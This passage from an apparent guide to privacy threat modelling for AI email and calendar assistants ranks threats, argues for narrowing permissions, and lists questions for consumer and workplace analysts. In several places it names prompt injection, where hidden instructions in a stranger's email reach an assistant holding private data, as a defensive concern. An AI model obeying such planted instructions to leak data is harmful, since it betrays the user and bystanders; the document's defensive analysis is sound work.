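- If merely copying a bystander's email to the provider counts as a harm of 0.1, a new threat affecting 100 to 1,000 people a year takes first place, with a middle score of 32. If it counts as 0.01, that threat comes fifth out of six.

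No experiment can settle the last assumption, because it depends on whether a copy nobody reads wrongs Tom. This is the main disagreement between people who put bystanders or the provider first and people who don't.

The order by frequency is much more stable. Multiplying only the first two columns gives 5 to 160 leaks a year to search and booking companies, but at most 1 from combined messages, 0.5 from hidden instructions and 0.02 from the provider's copies. Only leaks to contacts, at 0.25 to 10 a year, could be more frequent than leaks to companies. An analyst can be fairly confident that unnecessary details in tool calls are common, but much less confident that they do the most harm.

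### Choosing controls when the order is uncertain

A team doesn't need a reliable ranking of threats if one control reduces several of them. Suppose Ruth's assistant had the two limits suggested earlier, searching only for Priya's emails and receiving only busy times from the calendar. Then Tom's illness and the cardiology appointment could not appear in a query or an email, and the stranger's hidden instructions would never reach the model.

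If these limits halved every score in the table, they would reduce the total at the middle values by more than eliminating the top threat, which makes up 44% of it. Eliminating one threat would be better only if it made up more than half of the total. Injection could make up 98% if its score were at the top of its range and the others were at their middle values. But no known control eliminates injection without making the assistant much less useful, and reading fewer strangers' emails reduces that threat too.

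The halving is also an assumption, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. Limiting permissions helps whichever row of the table turns out to be the worst, which is a better reason to start with excess permission than any claim that it causes the most harm.

### Rare and grave harms

A single score can make very different threats look equal. A hundred trivial details in a search company's records, each with a severity of 0.1, score 10. A one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining 100 people's lives, with a severity of 100 each, also scores 10. Few people would treat these as equally urgent, because only the second could lead to a disaster that nobody can reverse.

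Averaging risk across users also obscures severe harm to individuals. If Ruth were hiding from a violent former partner, her address would matter more than everything else in the mailbox combined, but an average over all users would barely reflect it. Averages can also obscure harm to many people at once. If a provider has a million users, a theft of its stored data might add little to each user's average risk, yet it would harm most of them on the same day.

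An analyst should set some limits before calculating any scores. The AEPD treats Meta's Rule of Two as a minimum threshold, so an agent that combines all three of the rule's risky properties without supervision is unacceptable however low its average risk seems. The AEPD adds that the rule concerns security and is only a starting point for data protection. A privacy limit could use ordinary code to stop the assistant from giving a home address to anyone the user hasn't approved.

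Working backwards from the harm helps to find these limits. Liao and colleagues describe PRIAM, an older method that does this with harm trees. The analyst puts a harm at the root, such as a stalker finding someone's home, then adds the events that could lead to it and the weaknesses that would allow each event. LINDDUN starts from the data flows instead. An analyst who uses both is less likely to miss a serious harm that depends on an ordinary data flow, such as a pickup address in a seller's profile.

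### The order of questions

For a consumer assistant, the provider usually has to do the analysis, because users can't see most of the flows. A sensible order is:

1. Which single disclosure could put someone in danger or cost them a job, and can ordinary code block it?
2. What does the assistant read that its task doesn't require? Narrower access reduces most of the threats that follow.
3. Can a stranger's text reach the model while it has private data and a way to send it out?
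4. What does it send to companies and contacts that the user never sees?
5. What does the provider keep about people who aren't users, and how can they have it deleted? In private use, nobody else may have a legal duty to them.
6. What could one recipient work out from several messages?

In a workplace, the organisation has legal duties to clients and staff, and it can change the assistant's settings for everyone. Its analyst should start with responsibility:

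1. What is the purpose of each use, and who is the controller? The AEPD considers poor governance the basic threat, because without it nobody knows who is processing which data or why.
2. Which disclosures would break a duty of confidence or cause serious harm, and could the assistant make a decision that costs someone a job or a service?
3. Which records does each task need, and does the assistant's memory keep separate clients and purposes apart?
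4. Which customers, suppliers and job applicants can put text in front of the model? A business can't simply ignore strangers' emails, so it needs firm limits on what the assistant may do after reading them.
5. Which outside companies receive the data, in which countries, and under what contracts?
6. What can colleagues or clients learn by combining answers that are each acceptable?
7. What do the logs reveal about employees, who may not be free to refuse the assistant?
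8. Do the people who approve its actions have the time, training and information to say no? The AEPD warns against blaming a supervisor for faults in the design.
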